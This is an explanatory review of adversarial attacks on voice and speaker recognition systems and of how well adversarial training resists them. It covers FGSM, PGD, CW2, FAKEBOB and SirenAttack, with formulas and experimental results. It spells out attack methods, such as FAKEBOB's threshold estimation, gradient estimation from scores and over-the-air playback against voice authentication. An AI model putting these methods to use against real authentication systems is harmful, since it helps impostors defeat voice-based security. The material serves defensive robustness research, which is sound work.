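# Adversarial training and its limits against black-box and signal-processing attacks on voice systems

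## What are adversarial attacks on voice systems, and how does adversarial training work?

An adversarial attack on a voice system is a deliberate change to a recording that makes the system err while a human listener still hears the original words or speaker. Researchers call the altered recording an adversarial example. Adversarial training is a defence in which the developer generates adversarial examples against the model while it is still learning and trains it to classify them correctly. Both ideas came to audio from image recognition. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems*, date the first successful attack on a speech recogniser to 2015 and the first on a speaker recognition system to 2018. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, list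 remote authentication for financial transactions and access control in smart homes among the uses that make such attacks a security problem.

### From waveform to decision

A digital recording is a list of numbers, called samples, each giving the amplitude of the sound at one instant on a scale from −1 to 1. LibriSpeech, the public corpus of audiobook readings that Chen and colleagues used, has 16,000 samples per second. A typical voice system first filters out background noise and frequencies outside the range of the human voice. It then converts the samples into acoustic features, a much shorter description of the sound.

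Software computes filter-bank features by cutting the waveform into short overlapping frames, usually about 25 milliseconds long, measuring each frame's energy in a few dozen frequency bands, and taking the logarithms of these energies. The bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly matching the ear's frequency resolution. Computing mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) takes one more step, a cosine transform that converts the log energies into a smaller set of largely uncorrelated numbers. Many systems then add the rate of change of each feature over time, normalise the features to reduce the influence of the microphone and the room, and drop frames without speech. The model receives a matrix with one row per frame. This conversion is nonlinear, and Chen and colleagues point out that a small change to the waveform can cause a large change in the features.

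Speech recognition models turn the matrix into text despite differences between speakers, while speaker recognition models use it to identify the person talking despite differences in the words spoken. A speaker recognition system usually has three phases: developers train a background model on many voices, each user enrols by supplying recordings, and the system compares new voices with the enrolled ones. To compare voices, the model reduces each one to an embedding, a fixed-length vector that represents the speaker, and a scoring rule measures how similar two embeddings are.

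Speaker recognition covers several tasks. In closed-set identification, the system always picks one speaker from a fixed group. Open-set identification adds a threshold, and if the best match scores below it, the system rejects the voice as an impostor's. In verification, the system uses a threshold to accept or reject a single claimed identity. Chen and colleagues tested only closed-set identification because they expected the other two tasks to give similar results. For adversarial training they used AudioNet, a convolutional neural network trained to distinguish 251 speakers without an enrolment phase.

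### What makes a small change effective

Lan and colleagues write an adversarial example as x′ = x + δ, where x is the original recording, δ is the perturbation, and the model no longer gives x′ the correct label y. The condition ‖δ‖ < ε keeps the perturbation small, where ‖δ‖ is its size and ε is the perturbation budget. Audio researchers mostly measure size with the L∞ norm or the L2 norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single sample. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, which can stay low when many samples change a little. Chen and colleagues set an L∞ budget of 0.002, which in 16-bit audio, the usual storage format, is about 65 of the 32,768 steps between silence and full amplitude.

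An attack is targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, such as a chosen speaker's name, and untargeted if any wrong answer will do. Chen and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks, reasoning that they are harder to defend against.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses only a linear model to explain why such tiny changes matter. Suppose the model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker shifts every value by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight, all the shifts push the sum the same way, and it moves by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. For one second of audio (16,000 values) and ε = 0.002, the sum moves by 32m. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel. If all weights have size m, they typically move the sum by about 0.25m, less than a hundredth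 as much. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for small shifts to add up in the same way.

### What the attacker can see

A white-box attacker has full access to the model, including its parameters, and can therefore compute its gradients, which show how the model's error would respond to a change in each input sample. A black-box attacker sees at most the model's outputs. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) preferred to name each class of attack by the information it uses. They objected to "oracle attacks", a common term for attacks that read a model's scores, because it does not convey what the attacker can see.

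An attacker who can see a model's scores, such as the probability it assigns to each speaker, can submit slightly different inputs and estimate the gradient from how the scores change. FAKEBOB, an attack on speaker recognition, does this. Other attackers see only the model's decision, which is the final name or the transcribed sentence. Brendel and colleagues showed that this can be enough. Their Boundary Attack starts from an input altered so heavily that the model already misclassifies it, then takes random steps closer to the original, keeping only those after which the model still errs. On VGG-19, an image classifier, the resulting changes were about as small as those from two attacks with full gradient access. Their median squared size per pixel value was 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ and 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ for the other two.

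An attacker can also attack the target without querying it, by building or obtaining a substitute model and making adversarial examples for that model. This relies on attack transfer, the tendency of an example made for one model to fool another.

Researchers still divide attacks into score-based and decision-based, for instance in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026). *Back in Black* (2021) adds a category for non-traditional attacks and notes that transfer, score-based and decision-based attacks are typically designed to keep the L2 or L∞ norm small. Access alone does not describe an audio attack, so Lan and colleagues also separate optimisation-based attacks, which search for a perturbation, from signal-processing attacks. Kenansville is a signal-processing attack that removes parts of the sound and needs only the model's decisions.

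An attack is adaptive if the attacker designs it with the deployed defence in mind, whether it is white-box or black-box.

### The objective of adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for model parameters that give a low average error on the training data. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

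min over θ of E(x, y)∼D [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ denotes the model's parameters. The pair (x, y) is a recording and its correct label, drawn from the data distribution D, and E is the average over such pairs. The loss L measures how wrong the model's answer is. It is usually cross-entropy, which is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. S is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed perturbation that most increases the loss for a given recording and model. The outer minimum is the developer's problem of finding parameters that keep the average loss low even under these perturbations.

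In practice, training alternates between the two problems. For each batch of recordings, the training program attacks the model, replaces the recordings with the altered versions, and updates the parameters as in ordinary training. It then computes new attacks against the updated model for the next batch. Chen and colleagues trained AudioNet on 25,652 recordings for 300 passes through the data, with ten attack steps per recording, which added roughly 77 million gradient computations to normal training. The method needs supervised training and a loss function to attack, so they could not apply it to their other system, ivector-PLDA, a statistical model whose training is unsupervised.

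This procedure involves two independent choices. The first is the set S of changes that the model should withstand. For an L∞ budget of 0.002, S is the set of all perturbations that move no sample by more than 0.002. The second is the search method, which has to approximate the inner maximum because nobody can compute it exactly for a neural network. If the developer could solve the whole problem and reach a very low loss, the model would resist every attack within S, whatever information the attacker used. A low loss doesn't assure resistance to changes outside S. A poor search weakens resistance even inside S, because the model is never trained on the worst perturbations.

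Mądry and colleagues offered evidence that gradient-based search is good enough in practice. Using two standard sets of small images, they ran the search 100,000 times from random starting points around each of five examples per set. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but with very similar losses. They conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients will not find much better perturbations, though isolated ones with higher loss might exist. The conjecture is about searching within S, and they suggested that later work explore richer measures of perceptual similarity, which would change S itself.

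FAKEBOB and Kenansville test these two choices separately. Chen and colleagues ran FAKEBOB with the same budget of 0.002, so it searches the set that the training covered, but with a different method. Kenansville has no per-sample budget.

Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on random noise is a poor substitute for adversarial training, although it takes far less computation than attacking the model at every step. Their network for recognising handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples after ordinary training and 17.9% after adversarial training. Adding random noise of the same maximum size during training left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise. Random noise rarely points in a harmful direction, as the linear model explains, so the network learns little from it.

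### FGSM, PGD and CW2

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on examples from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which they devised to make adversarial training computationally practical. FGSM computes the gradient of the loss once, with respect to every input sample, and moves each sample by the maximum allowed amount in the direction given by the gradient's sign.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and looks again after each one:

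x(t+1) = clip( x(t) + α · sign(∇L(θ, x(t), y)) )

∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to x(t), the recording after t steps, and α is the step size, which is 0.0004 in the experiments of Chen and colleagues. For a sample with an original value of 0.1000, the budget allows values from 0.0980 to 0.1020. PGD starts from a random point near the original, say 0.1015. If the gradient is positive there, raising the sample increases the loss, so the first step moves it to 0.1019. A second upward step would take it to 0.1023, outside the range, so clipping sets it to 0.1020. If the gradient then turns negative because the other samples have changed, the next step lowers the sample to 0.1016. Each step updates all samples at once. PGD-10 denotes ten such steps, and a PGD-trained model is one whose developer used PGD to generate the training examples.

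Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the problem around. FGSM and PGD fix the size of the change and look for the greatest harm. The L2 attack of Carlini and Wagner, CW2 for short, has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest change that works, by minimising

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

where ‖δ‖ is the L2 norm and f is a function that falls to zero or below once the model errs. The constant c sets the balance. If it is too low, the search keeps the change tiny and the model still answers correctly; if it is too high, the search reaches an error quickly with a needlessly large change. The attacker therefore runs the whole optimisation several times and adjusts c by binary search. Chen and colleagues used nine rounds. A further parameter, κ, controls the confidence of the adversarial example, that is, how far beyond the model's decision boundary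 it must lie. They also used a hybrid, CW∞, which pairs the loss function of Carlini and Wagner with PGD's steps and budget.

### Measuring harm and audibility

Benign accuracy is the share of unaltered recordings that the model classifies correctly, and adversarial accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a given attack. A defence should raise adversarial accuracy without lowering benign accuracy by much. For untargeted attacks, the attack success rate is 100% minus the adversarial accuracy.

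The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the power of the speech with the power of the change made to it, where power is the average of the squared samples. In decibels, it is 10 · log₁₀ of the ratio, so a higher value means a smaller change relative to the speech. For example, speech with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.07 has a power of 0.0049. If no sample changes by more than 0.002, the power of the change is at most 0.000004. The ratio is then at least 1,225, and the SNR is at least about 31 dB. With the same limit on the change, the minimum SNR is lower for quieter speech.

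Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality (PESQ) is designed to reflect human hearing more closely. It uses a model of the ear to convert the original and altered recordings into loudness spectra, compares them, and gives a score between −0.5 and 4.5, with higher scores for less audible changes. Chen and colleagues caution that nobody knows how closely either measure follows human judgement. Lan and colleagues regard listening tests as the most direct evidence.

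Chen and colleagues' results for an undefended ivector-PLDA system, which had a benign accuracy of 99.8% on ten speakers, show how the three attacks differ:

| Attack | Limit per sample | Adversarial accuracy | SNR (dB) | PESQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.002 | 42.3% | 28.53 | 2.23 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.002 | 0% | 32.77 | 2.85 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 0.002 | 0% | 31.29 | 2.70 |
| CW2, κ = 0 | none | 6.5% | 52.99 | 4.24 |
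| CW2, κ = 50 | none | 0% | 30.44 | 2.46 |

FGSM changed the audio more than PGD but was less effective, because it computed the gradient only once and then changed every sample by the maximum allowed amount. CW2 at its lowest confidence setting needed only about a tenth of PGD's amplitude. It failed on 6.5% of recordings, possibly in part because of rounding. Chen and colleagues saved every adversarial example as 16-bit audio before testing it, and rounding can move an example that barely crosses the decision boundary back to the other side.

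CW2 can enlarge the change until the model errs, so an adversarial accuracy near zero under CW2 is little evidence about a defence. The SNR is more informative because it measures how large a change the attacker needed. FGSM and PGD work within a fixed budget, so accuracy under them is informative, but only as an upper limit, because, as Carlini and Wagner stress, a stronger attack may always find errors that a weaker one missed. They demonstrated this on defensive distillation, an earlier defence for image classifiers. It had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but their own attacks succeeded every time.

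## How well does adversarial training resist the gradient attacks it is built for?

Training a speaker model on PGD examples only partly protects it against PGD. In experiments with a perturbation budget of 0.002, it raised accuracy under PGD from zero to between 43% and 76% and lowered benign accuracy by about two to three percentage points. The range is wide partly because researchers trained their models differently and put different amounts of effort into attacking them.

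### Early experiments on speaker recognition

Jati, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems*, compared several ways of training a small convolutional network to tell 251 LibriSpeech speakers apart. They trained on 90% of each speaker's recordings and tested on the rest. Their attacks altered the waveform, which is what a real attacker can submit, whereas most earlier attacks on speaker verification altered the extracted features. Each training batch was half unaltered recordings and half adversarial examples. The perturbation budget was 0.002 in training and in the FGSM and PGD tests.

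| Training method | Benign accuracy | FGSM | PGD, 100 steps | CW2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| On FGSM examples | 82% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Lipschitz regularisation | 96% | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| On PGD examples, 10 steps | 92% | 73% | 43% | 9% |

Lipschitz regularisation penalises the model when a small change to the recording causes a large change in the output. It helped against FGSM but not against PGD. Training on FGSM examples was worse than no defence, even against FGSM itself. FGSM and PGD search the same set of allowed changes, so the likely cause is that FGSM searches it less effectively. White noise did not help either, leaving accuracy under PGD at zero and lowering accuracy under FGSM from 25% to 17%. Goodfellow and colleagues had already found white noise to be a poor substitute for adversarial examples in image recognition.

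Jati and colleagues used no more than ten PGD steps per recording during training because more would have been impractical, so they tested whether a longer attack would defeat the model. Accuracy was about 48% under ten steps, 45% under 20 and 43% under 100. They suspect that most perturbations reach the maximum allowed size within 20 to 30 steps, so further steps lower accuracy only slightly.

Pal, Jati and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Defense for Deep Speaker Recognition Using Hybrid Adversarial Training*, tried to improve protection by strengthening the training attack's search, which they did by changing the quantity it maximises. Their hybrid attack adds two terms to the usual cross-entropy loss. The first is a margin term, based on the score difference between the correct speaker and the most similar wrong one. The second is a feature-scattering term, which needs no speaker labels.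 It compares a whole batch of altered recordings with the originals and measures how far the model's outputs have moved.

On the same speakers and with the same budget, hybrid training gave 78.84% accuracy under 40-step PGD, compared with 75.55% for plain PGD training. Training with feature scattering alone gave 96.47% accuracy under a 40-step feature-scattering attack, but only 53.19% under PGD and 32.54% under an attack that used the margin loss of Carlini and Wagner. All three attacks changed each sample by at most 0.002. High accuracy under the attack used in training can therefore be a poor guide to accuracy under other attacks, even ones with the same budget.

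The hybrid attack's gain of 3.29 points is small compared with the gap between the two plain PGD models, which scored 43% and 75.55%. Pal and colleagues trained for 200 passes through the data instead of 30 and used a different optimiser with a learning rate that fell in stages. Neither study isolated the effect of these choices. The length of the test attack (100 steps in one study, 40 in the other) probably explains little of the gap, because accuracy in the later study was fairly stable between 10 and 100 steps.

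### Larger budgets and a comparison with input cleaning

A developer could also train with a larger budget. Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* on an x-vector network, which analyses a recording frame by frame and then pools the results into one vector. They trained it on 6,114 speakers, adapted it to 40 LibriSpeech speakers and tested it on 1,283 recordings. Their main gradient attack was the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without the random starting point.

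| Training budget | Benign accuracy | BIM, budget 0.001 | BIM, budget 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 100% | 2.3% | 0% |
| 0.0001 | 98.8% | 55.9% | 0.8% |
| 0.001 | 97.2% | 90.3% | 19.8% |
| 0.01 | 70.9% | 66.9% | 39.2% |

A training budget of 0.001 gave good protection against changes of that size and lowered benign accuracy by 2.8 points. Raising the budget to 0.01 doubled accuracy under the larger attack, but the model then misidentified 29.1% of unaltered recordings. PGD training with budgets above 0.01 did not converge.

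A model trained with FGSM at a budget of 0.1 identified only 46.4% of unaltered recordings, but 96.1% of recordings attacked with FGSM at the same budget. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Pal and colleagues describe an effect called label leaking that could explain the result. The attack uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the model can learn to infer the speaker from the perturbation instead of the voice. Such a model looks robust if the researcher tests it only with the attack used in training.

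Joshi and colleagues used adversarial training mainly as a baseline for defences that process the input before the model receives it. The baseline model was trained on PGD examples with random budgets up to 0.01. It was 75.5% accurate on benign inputs and 39.4% accurate under BIM with a budget of 0.01. Fine-tuning the model to tolerate random noise, then adding noise to every input, gave 98.0% and 97.7% respectively. Another defence used a vocoder, a network that regenerates the waveform from a spectrogram. Accuracy under the same attack was 99.5% when the attacker could only approximate the vocoder's gradients and 0.8% when the attacker could compute them exactly.

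The result for random noise is also in doubt. Chen and colleagues object that the attacks in this study did not properly account for the randomness, which an attacker can do by averaging gradients over many draws of the noise. When they tested such an attack, noise became ineffective as a defense. The comparison therefore does not show that cleaning the input works better than adversarial training.

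### The main experiment

Chen and colleagues tested adversarial training against a wider range of attacks. They used the same 251 speakers as Jati and colleagues and held back 2,887 recordings for testing. The recordings last about 12 seconds on average. Every test speaker also appears in the training data, so the experiment measures how well the system recognizes familiar speakers in new recordings.

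They trained one AudioNet model in the ordinary way and another on ten-step PGD examples. They state the budget of 0.002 for their attacks and give no separate one for training, so the training budget was presumably the same, as it was in the work of Jati and colleagues. The white-box results were:

| Test | Ordinary model | PGD-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Benign accuracy | 99.06% | 95.67% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 19.61% | 75.20% |
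| Accuracy under PGD, 10 steps | 0% | 58.19% |
| Accuracy under PGD, 100 steps | 0% | 53.83% |
| Accuracy under CW∞, 10 steps | 0% | 58.95% |
| Accuracy under CW∞, 100 steps | 0% | 55.56% |
| Accuracy under CW2, κ = 1 | 0% | 0% |
| SNR of CW2 examples | 55.87 dB | 36.96 dB |
| PESQ of CW2 examples | 4.47 | 3.91 |

The drop in benign accuracy meant that errors on unaltered test recordings rose from about 27 to 125. In return, the model withstood more than half of the PGD attacks, even when the attacks ran ten times as long as those in training. It did about as well against CW∞, which has the same budget but maximises a different loss, so its resistance extended beyond the cross-entropy loss used in training. By contrast, the feature-scattering model of Pal and colleagues was much weaker against attacks that used other losses.

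A better-tuned attack lowered the PGD-trained model's accuracy further. PGD's default step of 0.0004 moves a sample from its original value to the edge of the budget in five steps. Chen and colleagues conjecture that smaller steps make the search more stable because it is less likely to swing back and forth. They tried six step sizes on 1,000 randomly chosen test recordings, using 100 steps each time. At a step size of 0.00005, the model's accuracy fell to 47.0%. Sampling 1,000 of the 2,887 recordings would typically shift the result by only one or two points, so most of the drop from 53.83% probably comes from the better attack.

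Even smaller steps made the attack weaker again. The smallest was 0.00002, and 100 such steps can move a sample by at most 0.002. That is half the width of the allowed range, so the search cannot cross from one edge to the other.

The tuned result better estimates how the model would fare against a determined white-box attacker, although a stronger attack might lower it further. The 53.83% figure is a better baseline for comparisons with the other attacks because it comes from the full test set. On that set, the PGD-trained model scored 85.63% under FAKEBOB, which only queries the model, and 0.03% under Kenansville.

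### What CW2 shows about accuracy

Both models scored 0% under CW2, which doesn't limit how much an attacker can change a recording. Without a limit, the attacker could simply replace the recording with another person's voice, so the 0% scores don't show that adversarial training achieved nothing. The models differ in SNR.

The CW2 examples had an average SNR of 55.87 dB against the ordinary model and 36.96 dB against the PGD-trained model. Relative to the speech, the change to the audio had about 78 times as much power, or nearly nine times the amplitude, against the PGD-trained model. Adversarial training made the attack considerably harder to hide, but it still succeeded every time. The lower PESQ score of 3.91 also indicates a more audible change, though it is still fairly close to the maximum of 4.5. Without a listening test, it is unclear how many people would notice.

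The two SNR values come from slightly different attacks. Chen and colleagues started CW2 with c = 0.001 against the ordinary model and c = 0.1 against the PGD-trained one, because in their experiments the higher value helped to find less audible examples for adversarially trained models. This favoured the attacker, so it is unlikely to have exaggerated the benefit of training. A better search might still find smaller changes for either model, which would alter the size of the gap.

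Jati and colleagues had drawn a more pessimistic conclusion from their own CW2 test, in which their PGD-trained network kept an accuracy of only 9%. They judged the defence ineffective against L2 attacks, probably because training had used an L∞ budget. That may be partly right, since CW2 can change individual samples by more than 0.002. But low accuracy under an attack with no budget does not show that a defence failed. The PGD-trained AudioNet had an even lower accuracy, yet the attacker had to make a much larger change to fool it than to fool the ordinary model.

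In experiments by Joshi and colleagues, PGD training with a budget of 0.01 raised accuracy under the CW2 attack from 1.4% to 32.5%. This gain is just as hard to interpret, because they allowed the attack only ten optimisation steps for each value of c, and some attacks may have failed because the search stopped too early.

Accuracy under attack measures robustness only when the size of the change to the recording is limited. For an attack without a limit, the average SNR helps, but it can hide recordings that the model misclassifies after only a tiny change. A curve of accuracy against the size of the change would be more informative. Pal and colleagues plotted such a curve for 100-step PGD, with limits from 0.001 to 0.01. Accuracy fell as the limit increased for every defence they tested, and hybrid training stayed slightly ahead of plain PGD training.

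### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer speaker models remain vulnerable without a defence. *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2026) reports that ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used speaker-embedding network, was 99.66% accurate on unaltered LibriSpeech recordings, but untargeted PGD attacks against it succeeded 99.60% of the time.

Some recent work on defences leaves the speaker model unchanged. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) cleans the input and uses PGD as one of its test attacks. *NCCR* (2025) detects adversarial examples and still uses AudioNet, 251 LibriSpeech speakers and the attack software released by Chen and colleagues. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) tests adversarial training, but on the speech recogniser Whisper-small. The training weakened attacks on the waveform, but an attack on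 the speech features still caused a word error rate of 71.26% on LibriSpeech.

For speaker recognition, *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) still treats the study by Jati and colleagues as a critical baseline, but notes that it focused on digital white-box attacks. The 2022 results for AudioNet appear to be the latest detailed figures for a PGD-trained speaker model, though newer ones may exist. They don't show how much PGD training would protect ECAPA-TDNN, or people who enrol after the model is trained.

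## Does it also resist FAKEBOB and other attacks that only query the system?

PGD training protected AudioNet well against two attacks that only query the system. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary model identified 0.35% of recordings correctly under FAKEBOB, while the PGD-trained model identified 85.63%. Under SirenAttack, which also uses only the model's scores, PGD training raised accuracy from 0.38% to 86.73%. Both attacks could change each sample by at most 0.002, the same limit used in PGD training, and this protection depends heavily on that limit.

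### How FAKEBOB works

*Who is Real Bob?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced FAKEBOB, an attack on speaker recognition systems whose internals the attacker cannot see. The attacker submits recordings and reads the system's decision and the score it gives each enrolled speaker. Guangke Chen was also the first author of the 2022 study of AudioNet.

The attacker first combines the scores into a single loss to minimise. Let Sᵢ(x) be the score of speaker i for recording x, and let m be the true speaker. For an untargeted attack on closed-set identification, the loss is

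f(x) = max{ Sₘ(x) − max over i ≠ m of Sᵢ(x), −κ }

This is the true speaker's score minus the highest score of any other speaker. It turns negative when another speaker scores higher, and the loss stops falling once that speaker's score is higher by κ.

Open-set identification adds the acceptance threshold θ. To impersonate speaker t, the attacker needs a score that beats both the rivals and the threshold:

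f(x) = max{ max(θ, max over i ≠ t of Sᵢ(x)) − Sₜ(x), −κ }

Suppose θ is 1.45, the target's score is 0.40 and the best rival's score is 0.90. The loss is 1.45 − 0.40 = 1.05, because the target's score must reach θ as well as exceed the rival's. Verification involves only one enrolled speaker, so the loss simplifies to max{θ − S(x), −κ}.

The system does not reveal its threshold θ, so the attacker has to estimate it. The attacker starts with the top score of a rejected voice, which must be below θ. The attacker then raises the estimate by a tenth of that score's absolute value and alters the voice until its top score reaches the new estimate. If the system still rejects the voice, the attacker raises the estimate by the same amount and tries again. Once the system accepts the voice, the attacker uses its current top score, which must be at least θ, as the final estimate. For an i-vector system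 with a threshold of 1.45, this procedure gave 1.47 after about ten minutes.

To lower the loss, the attacker needs to know which changes to the waveform would help. FAKEBOB estimates the gradient with natural evolution strategies (NES), a method that tries random changes and compares the results:

∇f(x) ≈ (1 / (m·σ)) · Σⱼ f(x + σ·uⱼ) · uⱼ, for j = 1, …, m

In this formula, m is the number of queries, each uⱼ is a vector of Gaussian noise the same length as the recording, and σ is the noise scale, set to 0.001. The noise vectors come in opposite pairs, u and −u. If adding u gives a higher loss than subtracting it, the pair moves the estimate towards u, in proportion to the difference. Averaging many pairs gives a rough direction in which the loss rises.

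The gradient estimate is very rough for audio. AudioNet's test recordings average 11.7 seconds, or about 187,000 samples, so the gradient has about 187,000 dimensions, and 50 queries test only 25 directions. If the loss is roughly linear near the recording, the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true gradients is about √(25/187,000), or 0.012, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. With 300 queries, it is about 0.028.

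FAKEBOB then updates the recording much as PGD does:

x(t+1) = clip( x(t) − η · sign(∇f(x(t))) )

Here η is the step size, and the sign is negative because the attacker wants a low f. The attack repeats the estimate and the update until it reaches its iteration limit, but it saves queries by stopping as soon as it finds an adversarial example.

### FAKEBOB against systems without adversarial training

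In 2019, Chen and colleagues attacked three open-source speaker recognition systems: i-vector, GMM (an older statistical model) and x-vector. With perturbations limited to 0.002 and at most 1,000 iterations, targeted attacks succeeded 99% of the time on i-vector and GMM and every time on x-vector. The rates were the same for closed-set identification, open-set identification and verification. The average signal-to-noise ratio was about 30 dB.

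An open-set attack on the i-vector system took 86 iterations on average, or 4,300 queries at 50 per iteration. Impersonating someone of the opposite gender took 140 iterations, compared with 32 for someone of the same gender. The attack also succeeded every time against Talentedsoft, a commercial verification service, with about 2,500 queries on average.

Playing the altered recordings through a loudspeaker required a much larger perturbation limit of 0.05. With a portable speaker one metre from a phone, all the attacks on open-set identification succeeded against the i-vector and GMM systems. On the i-vector system, the success rate fell to 70% at two metres, 40% at four and 10% at eight. In a listening test, participants heard noise in 84.8% of cases when the changes were large enough to work over the air, compared with 10.7% for unaltered recordings.

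The researchers also tried four defences borrowed from speech recognition, mainly on the GMM system:

- Median filtering replaces each sample with the median of its neighbours. It stopped most low-confidence examples that the attacker had made without the filter, but only at settings that caused the system to reject at least 35% of genuine recordings, up from 4.2%. An attacker who queried the filtered system directly reached 90% success within 250 iterations, compared with 90 iterations for the unfiltered system.
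- Audio squeezing lowers the sampling rate and then restores it. At a mild setting it had no effect on high-confidence examples. Direct attacks on a system with stronger squeezing succeeded every time within 200 iterations.
- Quantisation rounds each sample to a coarser scale. The system then treated every frame as silence and gave no answer, even for unaltered speech.
- Temporal dependency detection transcribes the first part of a recording and compares the result with the matching part of the full transcript. FAKEBOB leaves the words intact, so the detector did no better than guessing.

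None of these defences changed how the model was trained. The median filter also shows why it matters which system the researcher lets the attacker query, because a defence can stop existing adversarial examples and still fail against an attacker who searches for new ones.

### Results on the PGD-trained model

In their 2022 AudioNet experiments, Chen and colleagues ran FAKEBOB directly against the PGD-trained model, so the attack could adapt to the defence. They also gave it 300 queries per gradient estimate instead of 50. Their earlier tests had a limit of 200 iterations, and they mention no change. If that limit still applied, the attack could make up to 60,000 queries per recording.

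SirenAttack searches for perturbations using particle swarm optimisation instead of estimating gradients (*SirenAttack*, 2019). Each particle is a candidate perturbation. In every round, it moves partly in its previous direction, partly towards the best perturbation it has found and partly towards the best one found by the whole swarm. Chen and colleagues used 25 particles and up to 300 runs of 30 rounds, for a maximum of 225,000 candidate evaluations per recording.

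| Attack | How it searches | Ordinary model | PGD-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.06% | 95.67% |
| PGD, 100 steps | exact gradients | 0% | 53.83% |
| FAKEBOB | gradients estimated from scores | 0.35% | 85.63% |
| SirenAttack | particle swarm guided by scores | 0.38% | 86.73% |

The test set has 2,887 recordings. The PGD-trained model identified about 2,762 of them correctly without an attack and about 2,472 under FAKEBOB, a drop of only about 290. SirenAttack caused a drop of about 258. The ordinary model identified only about ten or eleven recordings correctly under either attack, so the attacks were working.

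The similar results for the two attacks are a little surprising. In 2019, Chen and colleagues compared FAKEBOB with another particle-swarm attack, adapted from face recognition, on an i-vector system. FAKEBOB succeeded 99% of the time and the swarm attack 33%. The swarm attack did well when the original voice already had a high score for the target speaker, but it always failed when that score was −0.5 or lower. In that test the attacks had to impersonate a chosen speaker, whereas any wrong speaker counted as a success against AudioNet. The easier goal may have hidden the swarm method's weakness.

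### Why the protection carries over

Like PGD, FAKEBOB and SirenAttack search the set S, which here contains all changes of at most 0.002 per sample. Training that removes harmful perturbations from S should therefore help against both attacks, even though it used no examples from either.

This argument does not explain why accuracy was about 32 points higher under FAKEBOB than under PGD. That difference comes from the search. PGD made the model misidentify about 1,333 recordings and FAKEBOB about 415. Both counts include recordings the model got wrong without an attack. For at least 918 recordings, FAKEBOB failed to find a harmful perturbation that existed within the budget.

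FAKEBOB's crude gradient estimate was good enough against the ordinary model, probably because very small changes make that model err. CW2 needed nearly nine times the amplitude to fool the PGD-trained model. FAKEBOB has to make this larger change with the same inaccurate gradient estimates, so it is more likely to run out of iterations.

Early stopping also makes query-based attacks look weak by some measures. When Chen and colleagues attacked the undefended i-vector system, FAKEBOB and 100-step PGD changed the audio by almost the same amount (SNRs of 31.40 and 31.29 dB). Yet the highest-scoring wrong speaker outscored the true speaker by an average of only 0.10 under FAKEBOB, compared with 67.10 under PGD. This is because FAKEBOB stopped once the system made an error, while PGD kept increasing the loss.

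Low confidence matters if a later step, such as a filter or a second model, alters the input or the decision. It matters less for accuracy under a direct attack, because a narrow success still counts. Early stopping therefore cannot account for most of the 85.63%, since the search had usually failed on those recordings.

Lan and colleagues propose grading defences by how many kinds of attack they resist. A defence built from one attack's examples has medium generality if it also resists other attacks, and low generality otherwise. PGD training's results against FAKEBOB and SirenAttack would give it a medium grade. But both attacks share PGD's limit on how much each sample can change, so they are less varied tests than their different search methods suggest.

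### Could the model be hiding its gradients?

A defence can defeat PGD without making the model more robust. For example, if a system rounds its input before classifying it, a tiny change usually leaves the rounded input the same. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so PGD can't use it to find harmful perturbations, though they may still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) described this problem in defences for image classifiers.

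A black-box attack can reveal the problem. FAKEBOB compares scores at points some distance apart, so it may find a useful direction where the exact gradient is zero or misleading. A white-box attacker has all the information a black-box attacker has, and more. If the black-box attack still succeeds more often within the same budget, this suggests that the white-box attack failed for technical reasons and that the model is weaker than it appears.

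Athalye and colleagues listed other warning signs, including single-step attacks that work better than iterative ones and attacks that fail even with no limit on the size of the perturbation. The PGD-trained AudioNet showed none of these signs. Its accuracy was lower under ten-step PGD than under FGSM, and lower still under 100-step PGD. It was zero under CW2, and higher under both black-box attacks than under any gradient attack. These results are what one would expect if the gradients are informative, but they do not prove it, since a smaller step size still made PGD more effective.

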